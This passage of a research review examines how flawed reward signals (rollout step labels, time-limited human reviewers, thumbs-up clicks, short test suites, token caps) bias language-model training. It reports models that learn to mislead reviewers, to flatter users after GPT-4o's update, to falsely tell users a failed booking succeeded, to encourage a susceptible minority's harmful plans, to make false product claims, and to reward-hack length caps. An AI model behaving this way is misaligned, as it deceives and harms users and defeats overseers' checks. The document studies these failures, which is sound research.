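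On the hard problems in OlympiadBench, the corrected model still accepts only 47.8% of correct solutions, while the model trained on PRM800K accepts 87.3%. The low rate could come from leftover bias from failed rollouts, or from leaving out questions that were hard for the completer, which resembles dropping timed-out cases from a search dataset.

### The same solutions with different labels

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels with judgements from a language model. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group, labelled the same 860,000 solutions both ways. The rollout labels were hard labels from eight continuations. For the judgements, a 72-billion-parameter model classified each step as correct or incorrect. The team also trained models on PRM800K and on the earlier dataset of Wang and colleagues,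 starting each time from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training labels | Correct MATH solutions accepted | MATH errors found | Correct Omni-MATH solutions accepted | Omni-MATH errors found | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, data from Wang and colleagues | 96.6% | 18.9% | 95.0% | 4.0% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, data from Zhang and colleagues | 71.9% | 35.2% | 54.4% | 12.1% | 40.1 |
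| Model judge, same solutions | 94.8% | 33.5% | 95.4% | 22.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 90.1% | 48.0% | 86.3% | 29.8% | 56.5 |

The two middle rows make the cleanest comparison because only their labels differ. On the hard Omni-MATH problems, the model trained on rollout labels rejected nearly half of the correct solutions, while the model trained on the judge's labels rejected fewer than 5%. We would expect this if eight rollouts often fail after a sound step on a hard problem and the reward model learns from those failures. The human labels come from different solutions, all to MATH problems, so the last row's lead could partly reflect better data.

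The model in the first row errs in the other direction. It accepted almost everything and missed nearly all the errors on Omni-MATH, although its labels also came from eight rollouts under the hard rule. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues had trained their completer on an expanded version of the problem sets it was labelling. They found that completers work better on questions they have already seen, and such a completer would also recover from more mistakes. This is a guess, because the two datasets differ in many other ways, but the number of rollouts clearly doesn't determine the direction of the bias.

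Rollout labels are especially likely to miss errors in solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The completer continues from text that has already led to the right answer once, so at least one of its rollouts will usually succeed. Such solutions are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, people found an error in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct answers, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on only these cases, the one trained on Wang and colleagues' data located 3.8% of the errors on average, and the one trained on PRM800K located 38.2%.

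### Relabelling to discount recoveries

Xie and colleagues ran the closest test of whether bias in the labels carries over to the reward model, training the same model on raw and corrected versions of one dataset. They generated 128,000 solutions with about a million steps and gave each step a hard label from eight rollouts. The reward model trained on the raw labels accepted 77.8% of correct MATH solutions but located the error in only 21.5% of faulty ones. For the rest of the faulty solutions, it either flagged the wrong step or accepted the solution, and the researchers don't report these failures separately.

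They then asked another language model to examine the successful rollouts. If a rollout reached the right answer only by correcting the step under test, it no longer counted as a success for that step. This check can change a label from correct to incorrect, but never the reverse. In the last stage, the reward model rescored its own training data. Where its score differed from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaced the label, and training started again. They did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

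| Training labels | Average F1 | Correct MATH solutions accepted | MATH errors found | Correct OlympiadBench solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rollout labels | 30.4 | 77.8% | 21.5% | 60.1% |
| Recoveries discounted | 44.3 | 78.5% | 41.9% | 61.2% |
| Recoveries discounted, then iterative training | 57.4 | 79.8% | 55.2% | 60.5% |

(The published F1 figures are slightly lower than the harmonic means of the accuracies printed next to them. Calculated from those accuracies, the averages are about 31, 47 and 58, so the order stays the same.)

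The first two rows used the same solutions and starting model, so the change in labels must account for most of the difference. Stricter labels nearly doubled the share of MATH errors found without making the model reject more correct solutions. A smaller reward model with 1.5 billion parameters also improved at each stage, from 26.0 to 32.4 and then 39.0. These results are good evidence that the raw-label model was lenient towards recoverable mistakes because of its labels.

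In one of the paper's examples of this leniency, a solution claims that 481 is prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The model trained on the raw labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, the model trained on relabelled data gave it 42.6, and after iterative training the score was 35.8.

It is less clear whether the improvement came from discounting recoveries. The judge's instructions were to decide whether the step was correct, even if the rollout went on to reach the right answer. A judge with some mathematical ability could reject a wrong step without finding any correction in the rollout, and the reward model would then be learning from the judge's mathematical ability. A control in which the same judge sees the step but not the rollout would help separate the two explanations.

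The relabelling also raised agreement with human labels surprisingly little, from 66.5% to 69.3% for the completer that produced the training data. This could still lead to a large gain in F1, because a model finds the first error only if it judges every step up to it correctly. Part of the gain might also come from the cutoff below which a score counts as an error. If training on the raw labels shifts all the scores, a different cutoff could recover some of the loss, but the published results don't compare the models at their own best cutoffs.

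The iterative stage was meant mainly to correct false negatives, sound steps whose rollouts all failed. The share of correct solutions accepted rose from 55.7% to 61.9% on Omni-MATH but barely changed on OlympiadBench. As with students learning from a weaker teacher, this method has little evidence for correcting a wrong label when similar examples share it, which is likely for steps that are consistently hard to complete.

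### Choosing among finished answers

Better step labels also helped when Xie and colleagues used the reward models to pick one of eight answers. They tested this with four sizes of Qwen2.5 as the policy. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of problems. *Greedy decoding* means taking the answer the policy writes when it always chooses the most probable next token, and *majority voting* means taking the most common of the eight final answers.

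| Policy size | Greedy decoding | Majority voting | Raw labels | Recoveries discounted | After iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 66.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| 7 billion | 68.8 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| 14 billion | 72.7 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| 32 billion | 77.9 | 75.1 | 69.7 | 75.1 | 76.5 |

For the 14-billion-parameter policy, choosing among eight answers with the raw-label model gave 71.5%, which is worse than generating one answer greedily. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, it was 8.2 points worse than greedy decoding. The reward model seems to be picking answers that it scores too highly, an example of the winner's curse. But majority voting also did worse than greedy decoding for the largest policy, which suggests that the sampled answers were worse to begin with. A random choice among the eight would be a better baseline, but the tables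 don't include one. Comparing the reward models with each other avoids this problem, and discounting recoveries improved the result by 1.1 to 5.4 points.

The raw-label model may also have done worse because Xie and colleagues averaged the scores of all the steps in an answer. A model trained on rollouts predicts eventual success, so its score for the last step already reflects the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues found that using only this last score worked much better for such models than taking the product or the minimum of all the scores. The reverse was true for models trained on human or judge labels.

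In best-of-8 selection by Zhang and colleagues, the model trained on their rollout labels averaged 65.9%, against 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for PRM800K. This reverses the order on *ProcessBench*, though the differences are small and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%. The test scores only final answers, so rejecting a right answer with faulty reasoning doesn't improve a reward model's score, and lowers it if the model then picks a wrong answer.

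Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, also found rollout labels useful for picking answers. They chose among 128 to 512 answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy. A model trained on rollout labels averaged 66.3%, the same as one trained on a strong language model's judgements of each step, while majority voting got 63.6% and greedy decoding 52.3%. A model that learned both kinds of label and added the two predictions reached 68.3%, which suggests that the labels measure partly different things.

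### Too few rollouts or the wrong target

The errors in these labels have two possible sources. Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of the completer's success rate, and the success rate is not the same as the step's correctness. For soft labels the two can be separated. Take a sound step with a correct label of 1 and a success rate of 10%. The expected squared error is

$$(1-0.1)^2 + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{K},$$

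which is 0.821 for eight rollouts and 0.811 for 64. Nearly all of the error comes from the target, and no number of rollouts removes it. If the reward model's job is to predict whether this completer will succeed, the 0.81 disappears and the cap accounts for the whole error.

Most of the measurements suggest that, for judging correctness, what the labels estimate is a larger problem than the small number of rollouts. Xie and colleagues found that rollout labels differed considerably from human labels at every sampling budget they tried. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that rollouts remove the need for people to label each step but keep the labels tied to the final answer. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a reward model, which should judge the current step, from a *value model*, which predicts future success.

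Their comparison of hard and soft labels fits this view. The two gave similar results on three million examples. When they kept only the half of the data in which the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was, hard labels did much better than soft ones. Once the judge has confirmed that a step is sound, a hard label gives it the correct value of 1, while a soft label still scores it below 1 if some rollouts fail.

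Sampling noise still matters. If a completer succeeds 30% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 6% of cases and at least four succeed in 19%, so the same step could get a soft label of 0 or one of 0.5 or higher. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a model trained to match these labels exactly may overfit to the noise, and proposes treating each label as a count of successes out of $K$ instead. The noise should average out over enough similar examples, but a large network that sees each partial solution only once may memorise some of it.

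*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which covers problems that include images, concludes that steps with a positive hard label are least reliable when they have the fewest successful rollouts. The analysis assumes a distribution of success rates before any rollouts and updates it with the results. If every rate is equally likely at first, one success in eight rollouts gives an expected success rate of 20%, and eight in eight gives 90%.

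Requiring more successes for a positive label lets fewer mistakes pass but also rejects more sound steps. If a step needs three successes out of eight rather than one, a mistake with a 10% recovery rate passes 4% of the time instead of 57%, but a sound step with a 30% success rate passes only 45% of the time instead of 94%. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold, results got worse both in best-of-8 selection and on *ProcessBench*.

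None of these experiments compared reward models trained on the same steps but with different numbers of rollouts per step, such as eight and a hundred, so the effect of the cap itself on a trained model is still unmeasured. For hard labels, the formula predicts that the model trained with a hundred rollouts would accept more sound steps on difficult problems, and also more mistakes from which the completer can recover.

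## Quick human judgements: timed experiments and user feedback in products

The flaw-detection model predicts that a policy trained on verdicts from hurried reviewers who approve by default will produce more work whose flaws take a long time to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this prediction with real reviewers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A later check of the study's code cast doubt on about half of its results.

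### Reviewers with three to ten minutes

Wen's team trained language models on two tasks with known answers and had people judge the outputs from before and after training. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, a model gets a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers and argues for it. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, a program counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests, about 34 on average.

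For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they had time to read about a fifth of it. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

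The training rewards varied in how much effort lay behind them.

| Setting | Reward during training | Effort behind the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | Reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments | No time limit |
| Reading, general | Reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers | No set limit, but often only a minute or so |
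| Programming | Whether the program passes the two easiest tests | Two tests out of about 34 |

The researchers did not train a reward model for the programming setting because they had too few human verdicts. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers used two easy tests to imitate them. The results of these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different reviewers' verdicts. For the full test suite, the correlation with the reviewers' verdicts was 0.49.

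After training, the models were barely more accurate, but reviewers approved their outputs more often and made more mistakes.

| Setting | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

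The paper's summary gives the increases in the last column as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, and the relative increases are both about 60%. The column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

The other two columns show which kind of mistake grew. If accuracy stays the same, the change in approval equals the increase in wrong approvals minus the increase in wrong rejections, and the change in the error rate equals their sum. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, so almost all the extra mistakes were wrong approvals. With the general reward, wrong approvals rose by about 8 points and wrong rejections fell by 1. With the task-specific reward, wrong approvals rose by 11 points and wrong rejections by 5. Most of the extra errors therefore made quality look too high, as the flaw-detection model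 predicts, but with the task-specific reward nearly a third made it look too low.

The reviewers worked at least as hard on the trained model's output as on the original model's. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both. In programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests, while the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers had to rely on tests instead of reading the code.

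As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers and the full test suites. Accuracy improved, and wrong approvals rose much less. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, therefore seem to have caused the larger rise in wrong approvals. The experiment can't show how much of the reviewers' error came from the time limit, because everyone doing the same task had the same limit.

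### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts 2026) found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models scored a question, two answers and an argument without seeing the story. The policy saw only the opening of the story, cut to under 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, which compared the full and shortened stories, 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. Training can make such a policy's answers sound more convincing, but it can't teach the policy to answer most questions correctly.

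Better labels would not have solved this. Suppose that 70% of the confident arguments with quotations in a reward model's training data are right. Even if every label is correct, a model that can't check the quotations will give all such arguments a score of about 0.7, their average label, and a policy can earn that score by inventing quotations. The task-specific reward model was trained on labels from people who had no time limit, so its leniency probably came from not having the story rather than from limited effort in labeling.

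Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward setting, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They found no reward hacking, which they define as the reward going up while accuracy goes down.

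To isolate the effect of the story, they withheld it from the reward model and shortened it for the policy again, keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking did not return. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing context was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original setup. Llama 2 or the original prompt probably contributed too. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original claim, which requires only that outputs become more convincing without becoming more accurate. That could still have happened with accuracy near chance, and they did not repeat the study with human reviewers.

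They raise a milder objection to the programming results. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They did not rerun this setting.

The original researchers replied that they withheld the story on purpose. They argued that people with little time can't check every claim against a long story, so a reward model without the story stands in for them. This is reasonable to study, but it poorly imitates a three-minute reviewer, who can at least search the story for a name or a quotation. It also fits badly with task-specific labels from people who had no time limit. The paper presents its setup as standard practice and doesn't mention that the story is missing.

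The reviewers' verdicts are still valid measurements of how people judged those outputs, but the critique undermines the inference that ordinary training on human preferences would produce equally misleading answers, at least for reading. The programming result holds up better, because its reward was a capped check and most of the problem descriptions were complete. It suggests that a policy trained on two easy tests can learn to pass other short checks, including ones that people write. But it can't show that a reward model inherits the bias of a short check, because the policy was trained directly on the check.

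### Whether more time would help

A reviewer with five minutes might approve a program whose flaw takes twenty minutes to find. They may run out of time, lack the specification that the program violates, or know too little about a subject such as encryption to recognise the flaw. They may also like the program because its comments praise their design. More time helps with the first problem, but much less with the others.

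Studies that timed people's judgements give mixed results. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated overall (0.099). Among people who saw only an AI-written explanation, the correlation was −0.539, so longer times went with more errors. Participants given any supporting material averaged over 60% confidence in their wrong judgements.

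Correlations like these can hide a benefit of extra time, because people spend longer on hard questions. Suppose they get 90% of easy questions right in 20 seconds and 60% of hard ones right in a minute. The slower answers are less accurate, even if every answer would have been worse with half the time.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025), in which people corrected AI-suggested annotations, also found no simple correlation between time and accuracy. But after adjusting for other factors, it found that people who spent longer were more accurate. They left fewer of the AI's mistakes in place but changed more annotations that had been right. If the extra time caused this, it would reduce one bias and add a smaller one in the opposite direction. But it may just be that cautious people work more slowly. Skill mattered too, because accuracy was only 31% when spotting a mistake required a conceptual understanding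 of the annotation rules.

Hurried people can also be too harsh. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators checked machine-written descriptions against a source text for errors. Experts rechecked 20 annotations for each type of error and found that slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. The researchers suspect that annotators who couldn't quickly find a fact in the source marked it as wrong, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. Carelessness is another possible explanation, since only 24% of annotators passed the attention checks.

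Evaluators can also overlook an output's merits, and the damage then depends on whether they compare outputs or score them. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of output. Evaluators always recognise that the first is worth 1. The second is worth 10, but 60% of the time they overlook its value and rate it 0. In comparisons, the first wins 60% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry reward model gives it a reward about 0.4 higher. If evaluators gave scores instead, the second would average 4, which is too low but still well above the first.

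Removing the time limit doesn't guarantee good labels. The summary evaluators had no limit and still missed over half of the critical errors. Trust in the AI also matters, because a reviewer who has decided to trust an answer may not use extra time to check it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 70% of the AI's answers were correct, and people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57). Trust in the AI that wrote the answers was also higher among people who had an AI tool to help them check than among people who had only the document.

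A better test would randomly assign time limits to reviewers of the same outputs and count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. Evans and colleagues used a similar design for numerical comparisons, collecting answers from the same people at fixed times. A version with programs would also need some flaws that reviewers can find only with extra information or training, because more time alone should not reveal those flaws.

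### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Chatbot users give some of the quickest labels. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT‑4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the problem worse. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

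This is good evidence that user feedback can go wrong in a real product, but we can't tell from it how much of the change the clicks caused. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not describe the obvious comparison, a version trained without the clicks. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, preferences and usage, all of which seemed positive. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it during testing too. Some of the company's own testers, who spend much longer with each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". It's hard to say whether the extra time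 helped the testers notice the problem, because they also had more expertise than a typical user and knew the company's guidelines for the model.

A thumbs-up also differs from a five-minute review because the user has no time limit. Someone who enjoys hearing that they are right might still give a thumbs-up after an hour of thought.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Language models played the users and rated a chatbot's replies. The researchers then used a training method called KTO, which doesn't need a separate reward model, to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They repeated the process with new conversations.

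In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage those plans. More time to rate the reply would not have helped either group much, because the first lacked information and the second wanted approval.

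The chatbot could also learn to single out a small minority of users. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it used cues in their background descriptions to identify them and behaved well with most others. Averaging over users doesn't prevent this. Suppose, hypothetically, that the susceptible 2% approve of encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 40% of the time, while everyone else approves of encouragement 10% of the time and honest advice 80% of the time. Across all users, encouragement gets about 12% approval and honesty about 79%, so a chatbot that treats everyone alike should be honest. One that recognises the 2% can raise their approval from 40% to 90% by encouraging them, without losing approval from anyone else. Someone checking conversations at random would rarely see the problem.

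The researchers wrote these reactions into the simulation, so the results show what a chatbot can learn from biased feedback, but not how common such feedback is. Repeated training can also entrench a bias. Casper and colleagues warn that when developers keep collecting feedback on a policy's latest outputs, overrated features become more common in the data and underrated ones disappear. This leaves fewer good alternatives for later feedback to correct the error.

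### Ratings before and after the outcome

Sometimes the information a rater needs doesn't exist yet. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings given right after a conversation with ratings given once the user knew the outcome. In the main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. If the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot can please them by falsely claiming that a cheaper model has it.

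Liang and colleagues describe the difference between the two kinds of rating in terms of expected value. In simplified notation,

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)],$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $U(s)$ is how well the customer's choice works out in that state, $b$ is what the customer believes after the conversation, and $P$ is a separate model's estimate of the world. A false claim can change $b$ but not $P$. Suppose the right television is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A customer who is 90% sure of the chatbot's claim expects a value of 0.8, but if the claim is false, the real value is −1. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising customers' expectations, whether or not it gives them better advice.

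To create training labels, a language model played a customer, made a decision and compared two chatbots' services. In one version it judged them straight after the conversations, and in the other it first saw a simulated outcome of its decision. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained a chatbot to score higher on that model. With immediate labels, simulated customers became more satisfied during training, but the actual value of their choices fell below zero. With labels given after the outcome, both satisfaction and value rose. The experiment traced the effect of the labels through to the trained chatbot's behaviour, but the researchers did not measure the reward model's own errors.

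They also tested chatbots from both kinds of training on 200 people. The chatbots were trained with DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each participant rated the service right after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Chatbot's training labels | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Value of the choice | Buyers' regret rate |
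|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

(A choice that fails the requirement has a value of −1, buying nothing has a value of 0, and a suitable product has a value of up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable option.)

The first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although one gave much worse advice. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate labels, the first rating had no significant correlation with the value of their choice. They could not have found out whether the television had 8K resolution by studying the conversation for another ten minutes. Delaying the rating until the customer learns the result helps with this kind of error, and the customer needn't spend more effort on the rating.

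Even the later ratings could miss false claims, because people who didn't buy anything got no new information. A chatbot could falsely tell a customer that none of the televisions had 8K resolution and still get a good second rating if the customer left without buying one.

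## Audits of automatic checks: short test suites, length caps and quick model judges

Programs and language models can check outputs without a human rater, but these checks have effort limits too. A test suite covers only some cases, a training run caps the number of tokens in each answer, and a model judge does limited work before giving its verdict. An audit rechecks the same outputs with more effort and counts the verdicts that change.

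### Programs that pass short test suites

A program normally passes a test suite only if it passes every test. Adding a test can therefore turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, so longer suites can correct false positives but not false negatives.

Suppose a wrong program fails on a share $f$ of all possible inputs, and each test uses a random input. The probability that $n$ tests all miss the flaw is $(1-f)^n$, the same formula as for the probability that all $n$ rollouts in a set fail. If the program fails on 5% of inputs, two tests miss the flaw 90% of the time and 34 tests miss it 17% of the time. (In the APPS experiment, the policy had to pass two tests out of about 34.) If it fails on 0.1% of inputs, even 34 tests miss the flaw 97% of the time. Most wrong programs that pass a long suite are therefore ones that fail on rare inputs.

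*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) traces the point that unit tests rarely cover everything to a 2023 paper, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* The 2023 paper introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing programming problems.

More recent audits have concentrated on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects. A model writes a patch, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that skipping the test files that the developers' fix didn't change noticeably inflates scores. This is clearly an effort limit, because the skipped tests already exist and only need to be run. The paper also found that some patches were wrong even though they passed all the developers' tests.

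*UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests and found 36 tasks whose original tests were too weak. On the affected tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, 170 of the 599 patches that passed the original tests failed the new ones (28.4%). On those in SWE-bench Verified, a version whose tasks people had screened for quality, 92 of 584 failed (15.7%). These rates apply only to the tasks with weak tests, which make up 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the share of wrong patches among all passing ones could be much lower. The audit may also undercount wrong patches, since the extra tests won't have caught every flaw.

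*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes one such task, from the web framework Django. The developers' tests check the direct output of `escape()`. The change also affects `urlize()`, which processes web addresses, but the tests never run it. A patch that fixes `escape()` but not `urlize()` therefore passes every test. More tests of `escape()` would not expose the mistake, so what the tests cover matters more here than how many there are. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes coverage gaps of this kind from semantic blind spots, where tests accept behaviour that is only superficially correct.

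### Tests that reject correct programs

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that found errors in the opposite direction. The company examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

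The two audits are compatible because they rechecked different verdicts. *UTBoost* reran patches that had passed, so it could find only false positives. OpenAI chose tasks that models kept failing, where false negatives are most likely to turn up. Neither result estimates the error rate across all verdicts.

They also have different causes. Suppose an issue calls for a function to report an error when it receives a negative number, and a test requires exact wording for the error message that isn't in the issue. A correct patch with different wording fails, and adding more tests wouldn't change that. The fault is in the specification, so someone has to rewrite the test or the issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* also found vague issue statements that leave out requirements.

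Tests generated for an audit can also wrongly reject correct patches. If some of the tests added in *UTBoost* were too strict, some of the 92 rejected patches could be correct. *SWE-ABS* tries to prevent this by making its new tests independent of details specific to the developers' fix, so that they accept other correct solutions.

### Answers cut off at the token limit

Language models that reason before answering can write tens of thousands of tokens, so developers cap the length. If a model reaches the cap without giving a final answer, the checker has nothing to compare with the correct answer and scores the output as a failure. That score is fair if the model was repeating itself or heading for a wrong answer, but it is a false negative if the model would have reached the correct answer in a few more lines. Any error from this rule therefore makes quality look lower than it is.

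A length cap cuts off some models' answers much more often than others'. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared a small reasoning model with two versions of it that had further training, using 1,000 maths problems and a limit of 8,000 tokens. The original model ran out of tokens on 30.6% of its answers, and the trained versions on 12.2% and 2.0%. The cap could therefore account for up to 30.6 percentage points of the original model's apparent error rate, but at most 2 points for one of the trained versions.

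Counting cut-off answers as failures can make a score too low, and dropping them can make it too high, as with timed-out searches. In *GVS5H* (2026), a coding model reached a cap of 128,000 tokens on 150 of 500 runs. Many of those runs already contained a complete solution, and only 35 of the 500 ended with no code, which counted as failures. The model scored 66.8% with this cap and 70.0% with a cap of 250,000 tokens. Leaving out the runs without code would have raised the first score to 71.8%. With 500 runs, though, differences this small could be partly chance.

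Sometimes the length cap makes no visible difference. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted problems by difficulty, based on a model's repeated attempts to solve them. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of unfinished answers from 9.6% to 3.2%. But the sets of problems selected under the two caps had a similarity of 0.90 (the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either), about the same as the 0.88 between two runs under the same cap.

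### How the cap shapes training

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) explains what happens when a policy trains on these labels. For a given question, the average reward is

$$p \times r,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model finishes within the cap and $r$ is its accuracy when it does. The policy can raise its reward by improving either.

Suppose a careful method finishes within the length cap 60% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases, while a brief one finishes 95% of the time and is right in 65%. With unfinished answers scored as zero, their average rewards are 0.54 and 0.62, so training favours the brief method. If each method's unfinished answers would have been as accurate as its finished ones, the careful method's true accuracy is 90% and the brief method's is 65%. The cap also penalises methods whose typical answer fits within it, because answer lengths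 vary and some run over.

In Skywork's training with a cap of 8,000 tokens, the model at first failed to finish about 40% of its answers. Over the first 100 steps, the average reward rose because more answers finished, while the accuracy of the finished ones fell sharply. Accuracy within the cap started to improve only later.

An obvious remedy is *masking*, which means leaving unfinished answers out of the update. Most of these studies train with GRPO or a variant of it, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and each answer gets an *advantage*

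$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Masking sets the advantage of an unfinished answer to zero.

*DAPO* (2025), which popularised masking, reports that it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30% to 36% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. The paper then adds a penalty that grows with length, from zero at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. In the paper's sequence of changes, this penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. But it deliberately lowers the reward for long answers, so the reward no longer measures correctness alone.

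Later work suggests that masking helps most when the cap is tight. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested it at four stages of training. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, about 30% of answers exceeded it at the start, and masking gave a clear benefit. The benefit shrank at 16,000 and almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, training without masking scored higher, with 71.4% against 70.2% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% against 45.1% on a set of coding problems.

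*Part I* (2025) found a similar pattern and offered a reason. Many answers that exceeded a 20,000-token cap were repetitive or would never have ended, so failure was the right label, but with an 8,000-token cap, more of the answers cut off still showed sensible reasoning. The false negatives therefore seem to come mainly from answers that need somewhat more tokens than a tight cap allows, which supports the idea that errors occur near the limit.

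### Why masking can backfire

Masking removes the penalty for not finishing. In the example above, the careful method now scores 0.90 and the brief one 0.65, so the two are ranked correctly. But a method that finishes only 10% of the time and is right in 95% of those cases scores 0.95, the highest of the three, even though it gives a correct answer less than 10% of the time.

Skywork's researchers saw this happen when they left unfinished answers out of both the update and the group average. Finished answers became more accurate, but more and more answers ran over the length limit and the overall reward fell. They call this a form of reward hacking. Models trained with and without this masking were equally accurate on AIME 2024 with a limit of 32,000 tokens at test time, so they dropped it.

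Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, studied a training method that includes a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the average reward for each question. The critic learns from the same capped labels as a reward model. Dropping unfinished answers would bias it, because it would learn the average reward among finished answers only. For the careful method, it would predict 0.90 instead of 0.54.

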